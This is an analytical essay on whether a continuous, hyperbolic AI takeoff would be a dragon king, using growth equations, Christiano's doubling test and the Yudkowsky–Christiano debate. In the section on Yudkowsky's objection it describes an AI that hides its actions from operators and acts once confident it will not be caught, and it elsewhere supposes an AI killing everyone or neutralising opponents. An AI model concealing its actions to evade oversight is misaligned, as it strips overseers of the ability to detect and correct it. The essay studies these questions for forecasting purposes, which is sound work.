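# Whether a continuous, hyperbolic AI takeoff would be a dragon king

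## The basic ideas of takeoff, hyperbolic growth and dragon kings

An AI takeoff is the passage from artificial intelligence that is roughly as useful as people in research to artificial intelligence far beyond them. In some models, capability grows hyperbolically, which means that it rises without any large jump but its growth rate keeps climbing, so that the curve approaches a vertical line at a definite date. Someone looking back on such a takeoff could say that the extreme level of capability only continued the trend, since every point lay on one curve. They could also say that it was an outlier in a class of its own, because it was so far out of proportion to what came before and owed so much to a feedback loop that had hardly mattered earlier. In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, the physicist Didier Sornette (2009) named extreme events of the second kind "dragon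 kings", and it is not obvious whether a smooth, hyperbolic takeoff would be one.

The question is difficult partly because people conflate the smoothness of a path, the novelty of the mechanism driving it and the predictability of the result. These should be assessed separately. A path can stay smooth even when a new mechanism drives its last stretch. An event caused by a new mechanism can also be easier to foresee than an ordinary one, if the mechanism leaves traces while it builds up.

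### Recursive self-improvement

The idea of takeoff goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It would far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

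In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the step this rests on. A machine more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning then applies to its successor. Chalmers makes this conditional on intelligence being comparable between systems and on each machine doing what it is capable of doing. A war or a decision to stop could prevent the second.

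Researchers now call the process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems contribute to the research that produces better AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback, uses the term whether people still do nearly all the research or AI does all of it, and even if the gains fizzle out. Fizzling out is a real possibility, because Good's argument doesn't specify the pace of improvement. Each machine could be more intelligent than the last, with gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on forever, without any machine being even a quarter better than the first. Each generation could also take a century to develop.

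In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether takeoff would be sudden, with capability jumping from modest to overwhelming. Yudkowsky thought this was likely, and Hanson disagreed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later argued against Yudkowsky that takeoff would be continuous, meaning free of large jumps in capability. Older texts often call a continuous takeoff "slow", which is misleading because capability can grow extremely fast in calendar time without jumping.

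### The hyperbolic equation

To say anything about pace one needs a model. Let A stand for the capability of AI, and suppose that the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant k sets the overall pace. The feedback exponent r measures how strongly current capability speeds up further gains, so doubling A multiplies the speed of improvement by 2^r. There are three regimes.

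- With r below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises. Capability may still speed up in absolute terms (at r = 1/2 it grows with the square of time), but it lags behind any exponential in the end.
- With r equal to 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential, as with compound interest.
- With r above 1, the percentage growth rate itself rises with A. This is hyperbolic growth, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

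What would decide r in practice? One answer comes from the economics of research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which two effects hold research back. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, so output rises only with the number of researchers to the power λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones go, and a second parameter, β, measures how quickly. Now let AI do the research, and let A be the efficiency with which it uses computing power. Each gain in A then amounts to more researchers. If the stock of computing power stays fixed, the equation above comes out again with r = 1 + λ − β, and growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β. (Strictly, this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since nothing in the model makes any single system more intelligent.)

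For r above 1 the equation has a simple solution. Write g for the current percentage growth rate, which is dA/dt divided by A, or kA^(r−1). A small gain dA takes a time dA/(kA^r). Adding up those times from the present level of A all the way to infinity gives a finite total:

time left = 1/((r−1)kA^(r−1)) = 1/((r−1)g)

The blow-up time, t*, is the date on which this time runs out. Since k and A drop out of the final expression, the remaining time in the model depends only on how fast capability is growing now and how strong the feedback is.

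Each time A doubles, g rises by a factor of 2^(r−1), so the time left shrinks by the same factor. Every doubling therefore uses up the same share of the time that remained when it began, and takes a fixed fraction, 2^−(r−1), of the time the previous doubling took. At r = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The lengths of the doublings form a geometric series with a finite sum, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

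Here is what the formulas give for a capability that is growing at present at a continuous rate of 50% a year:

| Feedback exponent r | Time left to blow-up | Length of the next doubling | Each doubling as a share of the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no blow-up | 1.39 years | 100% |
| 1.1 | 20 years | 1.34 years | 93% |
| 1.5 | 4 years | 1.17 years | 71% |
| 2 | 2 years | 1.00 years | 50% |
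| 3 | 1 year | 0.75 years | 25% |

Raising r from 1 to 1.1 changes the next doubling (second column) by less than three weeks, too little to detect in a noisy record, but it gives the curve an end date (third column).

A rising growth rate is also weaker evidence for a hyperbola than it looks. Super-exponential growth means only that the percentage rate keeps rising, and hyperbolic growth is one kind of it. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continues, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out. That is very fast, but it is finite at every date. The equation dA/dt = kA^r has no room for such a path, since it goes straight from exponential growth to blow-up as r passes 1. Anyone who fits it to data has assumed the vertical asymptote, for every r above 1,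 by choosing the formula. (A lower limit on generation time, the time one full round of the self-improvement loop takes, would also rule out a true blow-up.)

### Doublings that shrink

The best-known illustration is usually named after the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, though its familiar numbers come from a 1996 piece by Yudkowsky, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and that AIs as capable as human researchers take over this work, running on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doublings after that take six months, three months and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … is 4, so the infinite series of doublings is complete four years after it began.

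In the notation above, this is the case r = 2, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The formula gives a different end date, however. A two-year doubling time corresponds to a starting growth rate g of about 0.35 a year, so 1/g is about 2.9 years. The dates differ because the equation assumes that researchers benefit from every slight speed-up at once, whereas in the story they have to wait for a full doubling before they think any faster. Even in a toy example, the treatment of the steps shifts the end date by more than a year.

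*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) uses a richer model and different numbers. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while people do the research, and every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. From then on, money buys more artificial researchers, who make computing cheaper, so the same money buys still more of them. Once the community is large, its relative growth rate is proportional to its size, which is r = 2 again.

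In his model, capacity becomes infinite in finite time for any budget above zero. If one year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much capacity as the whole human computer science community, this takes 4.62 years by his figures. It takes 11.11 years with a tenth of that budget and 21.51 years with a hundredth. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because feedback drives most of the growth near the end.

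All of this depends on the machines doing the research themselves. Computers have helped engineers design better computers for decades without causing a takeoff. The essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* estimates that giving human chip engineers much faster or much slower machines would have changed the doubling time of computing power from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen or nineteen. Computing speed was not what held the engineers back. So the feedback loop can have little effect for a long time, then a large one once the thing being improved is also what limits the work.

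Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Solomonoff remarked that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down near that point, and Chalmers notes that the laws of physics would stop the series. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that no one in the field is known for certain to believe in it. Researchers usually read t* as the date by which the model must have stopped applying because something it leaves out has taken over.

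I think the more useful point is how much can happen before then.

Even if a hyperbola fits the growth of capability for only a few years, it may fit across many orders of magnitude. Solomonoff conceded that "infinity is a bit high" but still thought the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within 11 years.

Some measures, however, can go to infinity without anything strange happening in the world. For example, if A is the average time a system works between mistakes, A becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes at that kind of task, though the system may be no better than before at anything else.

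### Black swans and dragon kings

A black swan is an extreme event that the observer could not have foreseen from the available record. Nassim Taleb coined the term, and his *Prologue to The Black Swan* gives such events three attributes: nothing in the past convincingly points to their possibility, their impact is extreme, and people invent explanations afterwards that make them look predictable. A common example is a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal adds to the turkey's evidence that the farmer means well, and that evidence is strongest just before the farmer kills it for Thanksgiving. The farmer expects the killing and the turkey does not, so whether an event is a black swan depends on who is watching and what they know.

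A dragon king is an extreme event that belongs to a different population from smaller events because an amplifying mechanism produced it. According to *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012), this mechanism need not be fully active in the rest of the population. "King" refers to the event's exceptional size and "dragon" to its unusual origin (Li, Sornette and colleagues, 2024, *New horizon in the statistical physics of earthquakes*). For example, a dry stick creaks as it is slowly bent because small cracks are forming, until one crack grows right through and the stick snaps. Sornette reports that in laboratory tests on composite materials, the final rupture releases many times more energy than the largest earlier crack, far more than the statistics of the earlier cracks would suggest. If such a mechanism produces detectable signs beforehand, the largest event may be more predictable than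 the small ones.

Li and colleagues list positive feedback among the mechanisms behind dragon kings, and Sornette and Ouillon's examples include systems that accelerate super-exponentially towards a finite date and then collapse. The equation for a hyperbolic takeoff describes similar acceleration, which is why such a takeoff might be called a dragon king. But we can compare the stick's snap with hundreds of small cracks, and it is much less clear what smaller cases we should compare an AI takeoff with. They could be earlier doublings of AI capability, earlier technologies, or earlier accelerations of the whole economy.

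## When a takeoff counts as continuous

People call a takeoff continuous in at least three senses. They may mean that capability doesn't jump, so each AI system is only somewhat better than the one before. They may mean that the effects on the world don't jump. Or they may mean that growth never departs from its earlier trend, so a formula fitted to the early years still fits the late ones.

A takeoff can be continuous in one of these ways but not another. Suppose capability has grown by 30% a year for a decade and then suddenly starts growing by 300% a year. Capability hasn't jumped, but the trend has broken. Or suppose a self-driving system gets slightly safer every month until a regulator licenses it. Its capability rises smoothly, yet the number of driverless cars on the road goes from none to thousands within weeks. A pure hyperbola has no jumps in capability and follows one formula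 throughout, but its effects on the world could still be abrupt.

Even if we look only at capability, we have to allow for small jumps, because AI systems improve in steps. Developers have to finish one improvement before they can use it to make the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* compares this to feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. Listeners often miss steps that short, but in AI research the steps may last months or years. A takeoff is continuous if the steps are small compared with the whole climb, though people can disagree about how small they must be.

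### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 Christiano proposed a test based on world output. A takeoff counts as "slow", his word for continuous, if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling, and so on. A worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, and Christiano thinks a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. If he is right, the economy should speed up a lot before it speeds up enormously.

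What would a pure hyperbola have to look like to pass? Let A in dA/dt = kA^r stand for world output for the moment. Growth keeps speeding up, so there is exactly one moment from which the next doubling takes one year. Each doubling takes 2^−(r−1) times as long as the one before it, so the doubling that ended at that moment took 2^(r−1) years. The curve passes if this is four years or less:

2^(r−1) ≤ 4, so r ≤ 3

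The table gives the results for several exponents.

| Feedback exponent r | Length of the doubling just before the one-year doubling | Growth in output over the four years just before it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 4.7 times | passes |
| 2 | 2 years | 3 times | passes |
| 3 | 4 years | 2 times | just passes |
| 4 | 8 years | 1.65 times | fails |
| 5 | 16 years | 1.48 times | fails |

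The comparison of eight years with two gives the same answer as four with one, because every doubling shrinks by the same factor.

A curve with r = 4 fails Christiano's test even though it is smooth and follows one formula throughout. A path with a huge jump can pass. If output grows by 19% a year for six years, a rate that doubles it every four years, and then rises tenfold overnight, a complete four-year doubling has come before the jump, as the test requires. So the test measures how steeply growth accelerates rather than whether the path jumps.

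### Precedents in world output

We can apply the same test to the past to see how unusual a failure would be. The main attempt is *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts. The group took estimates of gross world product (the total output of the world economy) from Wikipedia, which drew mostly on the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it calculated how many years, n, the economy had taken to double, then checked whether it had ever previously doubled in 4n years or less.

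AI Impacts found two exceptions:

- Between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, output doubled in 6,000 years. There is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The data are sparse, but at the pace of growth just before this period, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.
- Between 4000 BC and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years. It had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.

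If we take these numbers at face value, three successive doublings took 45,000, 6,000 and 1,000 years. A hyperbola would need an exponent of about 3.9 to produce the first drop in doubling time and about 3.6 to produce the second, both above the limit of 3.

The Industrial Revolution isn't on the list. The nearest miss is the 300 years after 1300, when output doubled though it hadn't doubled in the preceding 1,200 years. But output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so some of the growth after 1300 was recovery.

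Two prehistoric cases are weak evidence, since nobody measured output in 4000 BC. Christiano had meant to set the threshold beyond historical precedent. He suspects that better data will make both accelerations look less sharp, but accepts that a fourfold shortening still won't look very strange. A takeoff that failed his test would therefore be more like the arrival of farming, though vastly faster, than like something without precedent.

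### World output as a yardstick

Smooth progress in AI can also fail to show up in world output. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still be too small a part of the economy to affect total output until it is nearly transformative.

A reply to that post, evidently by Christiano, gives a numerical example. It assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, which raises the total from two to four times human output. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so the total roughly doubled over those four years. With a little growth in human output, the increase is just enough to pass.

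If AI output instead grows fivefold every year, then by the same arithmetic the economy grows by only about a third in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff fails the test. It fails even though AI output grows at a steady exponential rate (r = 1), because a fast-growing sector is being added to a much larger slow-growing one.

The reply raises its author's estimate of the probability that takeoff would fail the test from 30% to between 40% and 50%, mostly because of scenarios close to the boundary. Several things would make output change more gradually than this model implies. For example, people and AI systems may be more productive together than apart, and computers and other capital can't multiply as quickly as AI labour. On the other hand, most AI systems might work on AI research, which employs only a small minority of people. Progress could then speed up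 once AI output matched the work of millions of people, long before it matched the work of billions.

Whether a takeoff counts as continuous also depends on how one values that research. Ordinary statistics might show a sudden takeoff where "alien accountants" who valued everything on Earth by its future returns would record a gradual one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author for the AI Impacts search, objects more broadly to using GDP. He argues that growth is an effect of AI capabilities and lags behind them while firms design products and build factories. He cares more about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. That could come years before or after growth speeds up.

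He gives a scenario for each kind of error. In the first, AI research advances visibly and gradually, with plenty of warning, but inventions take years to reach the economy. AI is vastly better by the time they do, so growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period at 30%. This takeoff fails the test even though it is gradual in the ways he cares about. In the second, a government gathers most of the country's computing power and abruptly obtains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff passes the test even though the point of no return came early and with little warning.

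Kokotajlo also noted that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output was apparently still on its old trend. Christiano replied that the leading countries were already growing unusually fast. By his figures, the United Kingdom's population grew by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, while the world's population had grown by less than 0.1% a year before 1500. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than the world total. Using their output solves part of the problem, but it doesn't help if AI changes who holds power before it changes production anywhere.

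His own proposal is to judge a takeoff by the period before the point of no return. It is slower to the extent that smaller failures give warning, AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried, many projects share in the progress, and the world has already become strange. These criteria are closer to what people want to know, but he admits they lack precise scoring rules.

### Yudkowsky's objection that continuity is cheap

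Yudkowsky accepts that any extremely powerful AI will have precursors, but he thinks this concedes almost nothing, because one can always find some step in the process that was continuous. Even after a very abrupt takeoff, people could point to earlier systems that led up to it. The effects of those systems, and people's responses to them, may still have changed suddenly.

His clearest example is concealment. Before any AI can hide its actions from its operators completely, one will be able to hide 95% of what its actions mean, though perhaps only two hours earlier. The weaker system does nothing because it expects to be caught, while the stronger one acts because it is confident that nobody will notice. The ability to conceal has risen smoothly from 95% to 100%, but the behaviour has gone from harmless to dangerous. The weaker system's caution may even have reassured the operators.

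He also expects little warning from the economy. He argues that regulation already holds back growth more than a shortage of ideas does. If a vaccine takes a day to design and far longer to approve, an AI that designs it in an hour hardly speeds up its release. World output could therefore stay near its trend until an AI is powerful enough to ignore the rules.

Christiano replies that he expects earlier systems to be able to do practically the same thing as the final one, which is a stronger claim than that precursors will exist. If some AI could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, then another AI, years earlier, could have done it in a month, so the earlier AI would have reached that level first. By the same reasoning, AI should overtake human researchers when it improves at about their pace, with doublings of around a year, rather than only when its doublings take ten seconds.

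He thinks progress will be smooth because so many people will be working on it. Large leaps are most common in neglected areas, where a new team can make gains that nobody has tried for. In a field with enormous investment, somebody has usually taken the easy gains already.

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret human evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains are similar, but only humans build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky takes this as evidence that a modest change in design can greatly increase what a mind can do. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for usefulness in technology, so usefulness could rise sharply as a side effect. He argues that AI developers do select for usefulness and will build the moderately useful systems that evolution skipped. Yudkowsky responds that the large gain was possible whatever evolution was selecting for, and that developers could come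 across it too.

Christiano also describes a way he could be wrong. He would expect a sudden takeoff if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to the AI's capabilities, and then changed their minds.

His answer works better for usefulness than for concealment. If AI becomes useful by degrees, we should see its value grow across many industries, and a long period without such growth would count against him. But an earlier system that could do nearly the same harm gives no warning if it has a good reason to hold back. A gradualist would then have to argue that weaker systems will misjudge their chances and get caught. That may well be true, but it is a claim about AI behavior, and smooth growth in capability doesn't support it.

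### The choice of measure

So far we have assumed that there is a right way to put numbers on capability, but chess suggests there may not be one. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo, the standard rating system. Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, where the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, so steady gains in Elo are exponential gains in strength. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the same record can be called linear or exponential, and that it isn't clear that either description is better.

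The feedback exponent also changes with the scale. If A follows dA/dt = kA^r, then another measure B = A^s, with s > 0, follows an equation of the same form with the exponent 1 + (r−1)/s. For example, a takeoff with r = 4 has an exponent of 2.5 when measured by A². It would fail Christiano's test if world output rose in proportion to A, but pass if output rose in proportion to A².

The blow-up time, t*, depends less on the choice of measure. Squaring A or taking its logarithm leaves t* unchanged, because A² and log A both go to infinity whenever A does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does. If one of two similar measures has a vertical asymptote, so does the other.

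Mean time between failures and reliability are not similar in this sense. Suppose a system fails at 10% of its tasks and its developers lower that rate by one percentage point every month. The system averages 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and the average becomes infinite at ten months. This is an exact hyperbola with r = 2, yet reliability rose in a straight line from 90% to 100%. Physicists call similar artefacts coordinate singularities. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that this came from his choice of coordinates.

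The same problem affects one of the best-known measures of AI progress, the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long skilled people need. As a simplification, suppose an AI makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate h per hour's worth of work. It then completes a task of length T with probability e^(−hT), so its time horizon is ln 2/h, or about 0.69/h. Halving the rate of mistakes doubles the horizon, and if the rate fell linearly to zero, the horizon would rise to infinity along a hyperbola.

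An infinite horizon would mean that the model never failed at the kinds of task in METR's benchmark, however long they were. It might still lack creativity, or need far more examples than a person to learn something new. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. The horizon also measures the length of tasks rather than speed, so a longer one needn't shorten the time it takes to build the next generation of AI. If time horizons began to rise almost vertically, the cause could be a hyperbolic takeoff, but it could also be that models had almost stopped making mistakes on routine computer work.

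## Whether a continuous takeoff would end sooner than a sudden one

Raemon (2024) argued in the LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* that a continuous takeoff might well leave the world less time than a sudden one, although the word “slow” suggests it would leave more. If weaker AI is already useful in research, it speeds up the work on stronger AI. Overwhelming AI could then arrive years earlier than in a world where AI hardly mattered until a sudden jump.

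"Faster" can mean at least three things here:

- Large effects begin earlier, so AI starts to transform research or the economy at an earlier date.
- The end comes earlier, so AI far beyond people exists at an earlier date.
- The passage takes less time, so fewer months or years separate AI that is roughly as useful as human researchers from AI far beyond them.

A commenter on Raemon's post compares driving from Los Angeles to New York on Monday with flying there on Friday. The driver may arrive first, but it would be odd to call the flight slower for that reason.

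A sudden takeoff would normally be shorter than a continuous one, since a jump takes hardly any time. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to AI Impacts, he defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. If world output doubled over four years and then over one, the takeoff could easily be "slow" by Christiano's definition but "moderate" by Bostrom's.

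A continuous takeoff can also be short. Another commenter on Raemon's post imagines that superintelligence takes 10^34 computing operations to train, while an AI that transforms the world without being superintelligent takes 3 × 10^33. If developers scale up their training runs by a factor of 3.3 in a year, the two arrive a year apart without any jump. If developers need decades to reach that scale, the takeoff is still smooth and short, but it is far off.

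### The dispute from 2008 to 2024

Hanson's side of the 2008 debate was only partly about timing. According to a commenter on Raemon's post, he cared about how much faster AI would improve than people do. Hanson argued that the progress of people and AI would stay linked, because people can learn from AIs, use them and share ideas about them. Progress could then be extremely fast without AI leaving everyone behind. He also expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the later debate, suggests that this makes his position less relevant now, because machine learning has advanced so much faster than brain uploading.

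Yudkowsky's equations from 2008, which *Modelling Continuous Progress*, a 2020 essay, reproduces, describe the same loop as his 1996 story of researchers running on the computers they improve. While people do the research, computing speed s grows exponentially with calendar time t, so s = e^t. After that, progress depends on the working time the researchers experience, y:

dy/dt = s = e^y

It follows that ds/dt = s², so r is 2 again. If speed was doubling every eighteen months before then, it reaches infinity about 2.2 years after the switch. So even in this model, where the feedback arrives all at once with the first human-level AI, capability breaks from its earlier trend but doesn't jump.

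Christiano (2018) titled one section of *Takeoff speeds* "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He wrote that he and his opponents disagree mainly about the period before superintelligent AI, and that slow takeoff seems to mean that AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner". This claim is about when large effects begin. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

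Whether a continuous takeoff would end sooner than a sudden one depends on how the two are compared. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the post online, and Yudkowsky called its phrasing disingenuous. If both curves reach superintelligence on the same date, the continuous curve has to rise earlier. But the two sides disagree about when superintelligence becomes reachable, because that depends on how capability grows. Yudkowsky argued that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to come later, counting from the present. In his version of the graph, the continuous curve starts to climb a little before the sudden one peaks and reaches its own peak afterwards.

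He also rejected Christiano's description of the sudden view, in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000%. He expected output to stay on trend until an AI killed everyone within seconds, so his sudden takeoff would be visible for by far the shortest time.

Raemon "weakly" expects a smooth takeoff to finish earlier on average than a sharp one, because AI resources feed into further AI resources all along the way. In a sharp takeoff, developers don't seriously apply AI to AI research until near the end. Most of the post is a complaint about terminology, but its own title may confuse readers, because "even faster takeoff" sounds like a claim about how long the takeoff lasts, and Raemon's reason supports only an earlier finish.

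### A race between two paths

The argument for an earlier finish needs four premises.

1. Before AI becomes overwhelmingly capable, some AI will be good enough to speed up AI research.
2. On a continuous path, researchers use that AI as it improves. On a sudden path, they get little help from AI until just before the jump.
3. Both paths start from the same capability and the same rate of progress.
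4. The sudden path can't jump until it has climbed about as far as the continuous path has to climb.

Suppose both paths start at a capability of 1 and a continuous growth rate of 20% a year, and the race ends when capability has risen at least tenfold. The continuous path is a hyperbola with r = 2, so its capability after t years is 1/(1 − 0.2t). It reaches ten times its starting capability after 4.5 years and blows up at t* = 1/0.2 = 5 years.

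The sudden path grows exponentially, as e^(0.2t), until it jumps. If it can't jump before it has grown tenfold, it takes ln 10/0.2, or 11.5 years, to reach that point. The continuous path grows tenfold seven years sooner.

Yudkowsky objects to the fourth premise. He thinks a sudden takeoff would come from a design that generalises very widely, as the human brain does, and that developers might find one while their other systems are still fairly weak. The hyperbolic path takes 4.5 years, during which the exponential path grows by a factor of e^0.9, or about 2.5. If the jump requires a 2.5-fold gain, the two paths finish together, and if it requires less, the sudden path finishes first.

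The table shows two versions of the sudden path. Large effects count as beginning when capability grows by at least 40% a year, twice the starting rate. A jump is assumed to take no time and to go past tenfold.

| Path | Large effects begin | Tenfold capability | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, r = 2 | 2.5 years | 4.5 years | 2 years |
| Exponential, then a jump at tenfold | 11.5 years | 11.5 years | none |
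| Exponential, then a jump at twofold | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | none |

If the jump comes at twofold, the result is the graph Yudkowsky described. The continuous path has large effects a year earlier but finishes a year later. Christiano could be right about when the effects begin even if Raemon is wrong about when the takeoff ends. In both versions, the sudden takeoff takes less time to go from its first large effects to its finish.

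How low the jump has to be depends on the strength of the feedback. If T is the gain that the sudden path needs before it can jump, it finishes first when

ln T < (1 − 10^−(r−1))/(r−1)

The starting growth rate cancels out, since it speeds up or slows down both paths equally. The break-even values are:

| Feedback exponent r | Hyperbola reaches tenfold | Sudden path finishes first if it can jump at less than |
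|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.3 years | 7.8-fold |
| 1.5 | 6.8 years | 3.9-fold |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 2.5-fold |
| 3 | 2.5 years | 1.6-fold |

A continuous takeoff ends sooner the more AI helps researchers along the way, and its smoothness has no effect on the date. When this feedback is weak, the continuous path has only a small advantage and even a fairly late jump beats it, but when the feedback is strong, a jump has to come almost at once to end sooner.

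The second premise also leaves out a hyperbola that ends in a jump. Suppose researchers use AI all along, as on the continuous path, and then find a much better design when capability has risen fivefold. They reach that point after four years, half a year before the pure hyperbola reaches tenfold. Adding a jump to a path can only make it end sooner. Raemon's comparison works because it pairs the jump with a long period in which AI contributes little to AI research, and a sudden takeoff needn't have such a period.

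### Switching the feedback on gradually

*Modelling Continuous Progress* covers the cases between a pure hyperbola, which has full feedback from the start, and a pure exponential, which gets no boost before its jump. It builds on a formula from Bostrom, in which the rate of improvement equals optimisation power (the effort put into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve).

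Constant human effort has so far coincided with roughly exponential growth in capability, A, so the essay assumes that recalcitrance falls as 1/A. With constant outside effort c, this gives dA/dt = cA. If the system also puts all of its own capability into improving itself, the total effort becomes c + A, and dA/dt = (c + A)A = cA + A². The A² term makes the growth hyperbolic and dominates as A grows.

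Bostrom's scenario switches that term on in one go, when the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the broad abilities of a person) comes into use. The essay phases it in instead:

dA/dt = cA + s·f(A)·A²

f(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(A−T)))

Here f(A) is the fraction of its capability that the system can usefully apply to improving itself. It rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve and passes one half at T, the capability level that counts as AGI. The constant d sets how abrupt the rise is. A small d gives a long, gentle rise, and an infinite d gives Bostrom's switch. The constant s scales the strength of self-improvement once it is available, so abruptness and speed can be set independently.

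In one set of runs, the path with d = 0.5 reached AGI at time 1.5, while the path with an abrupt switch reached it after time 2. The more gradual the switch, the earlier growth rose above the exponential trend. Changing the outside effort or the AGI level mostly shifted the curves in time without changing their slopes.

Another run used s = 5, c = 1, a starting capability of 1 and T = 3. The essay applied this run to the world economy, an assumption it called "irresponsible", by setting the doubling time without self-improvement at about 23 years. The most gradual path then included doublings of nine years, four years and about one year. On the abrupt path, the economy kept doubling every 23 years until it doubled in about a year "out of nowhere". The gradual path is therefore "slow" by Christiano's doubling test, though it took only two tries to find settings that gave this result.

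The same equation also gives end dates. With d = 1, the doublings take about ten years, three years and one year, close to those of the gradual run. For these settings the timetable is:

| Path | Reaches AGI | From AGI to infinity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual switch, d = 1 | 13 years | 2.6 years | 15 years |
| Abrupt switch | 36 years | 2.1 years | 39 years |

The continuous takeoff ends more than twenty years sooner than the sudden one, although it takes slightly longer after AGI. It reaches AGI earlier because AI provides some help from the start. It is slower after that because, at the AGI level, only half of its capability goes into self-improvement, whereas the sudden takeoff immediately uses all of its capability for this.

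None of this answers Yudkowsky, because T is the same in every run. The abrupt path switches when capability has tripled. With everything else fixed, it would finish first if it switched before capability had risen by about 39%. That is very early, but the settings also give the gradual path unusually strong feedback, with self-improvement adding about 60% to its growth rate even at the start.

In the comments, the essay's author points out that even most of the continuous runs are steep, so one project might still get far ahead of the rest. Suppose the second project in the race above follows the same hyperbola three months behind the first. When the leader reaches tenfold capability, the follower is at 6.7, so the leader is 1.5 times as capable. When the leader reaches a hundredfold, the follower is at 16.7, and the leader is six times as capable, though neither project has jumped. So even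 on a continuous path, Hanson's question of whether anyone can keep up remains open, and the answer depends on how much the projects learn from one another.

### How long the weak stage lasts

Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky doesn't think this guarantees much time between the two. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where the multiplication factor is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. At 0.999 the reaction dies out, and at 1.001 it grows until something stops it. He notes that the first reactor, built in Chicago, also went through an almost critical stage, but only about an hour before it became critical.

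The comparison allows for a gradual build-up. Suppose each unit of progress made by people improves AI enough for it to add m units, these lead to another m², and so on. For m below 1, the total is 1/(1 − m) units, so research runs at twice its unaided pace when m is 0.5, ten times when m is 0.9 and a hundred times when m is 0.99. If m climbed steadily from 0.5 to 1 over five years, research would be running at ten times its unaided pace a year before m reached 1. If m made the same climb in an hour, nobody would have time to use the extra progress.

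So Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree on the shape of the curve and still disagree about the date. Christiano expects AI to eventually double the productivity of AI research. The next doubling might take another six months, and the one after that three months. Yudkowsky thinks the weak stage may last a month, or even an hour. He points out that people took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to barely being able to build AI, which is a very short time on an evolutionary scale.

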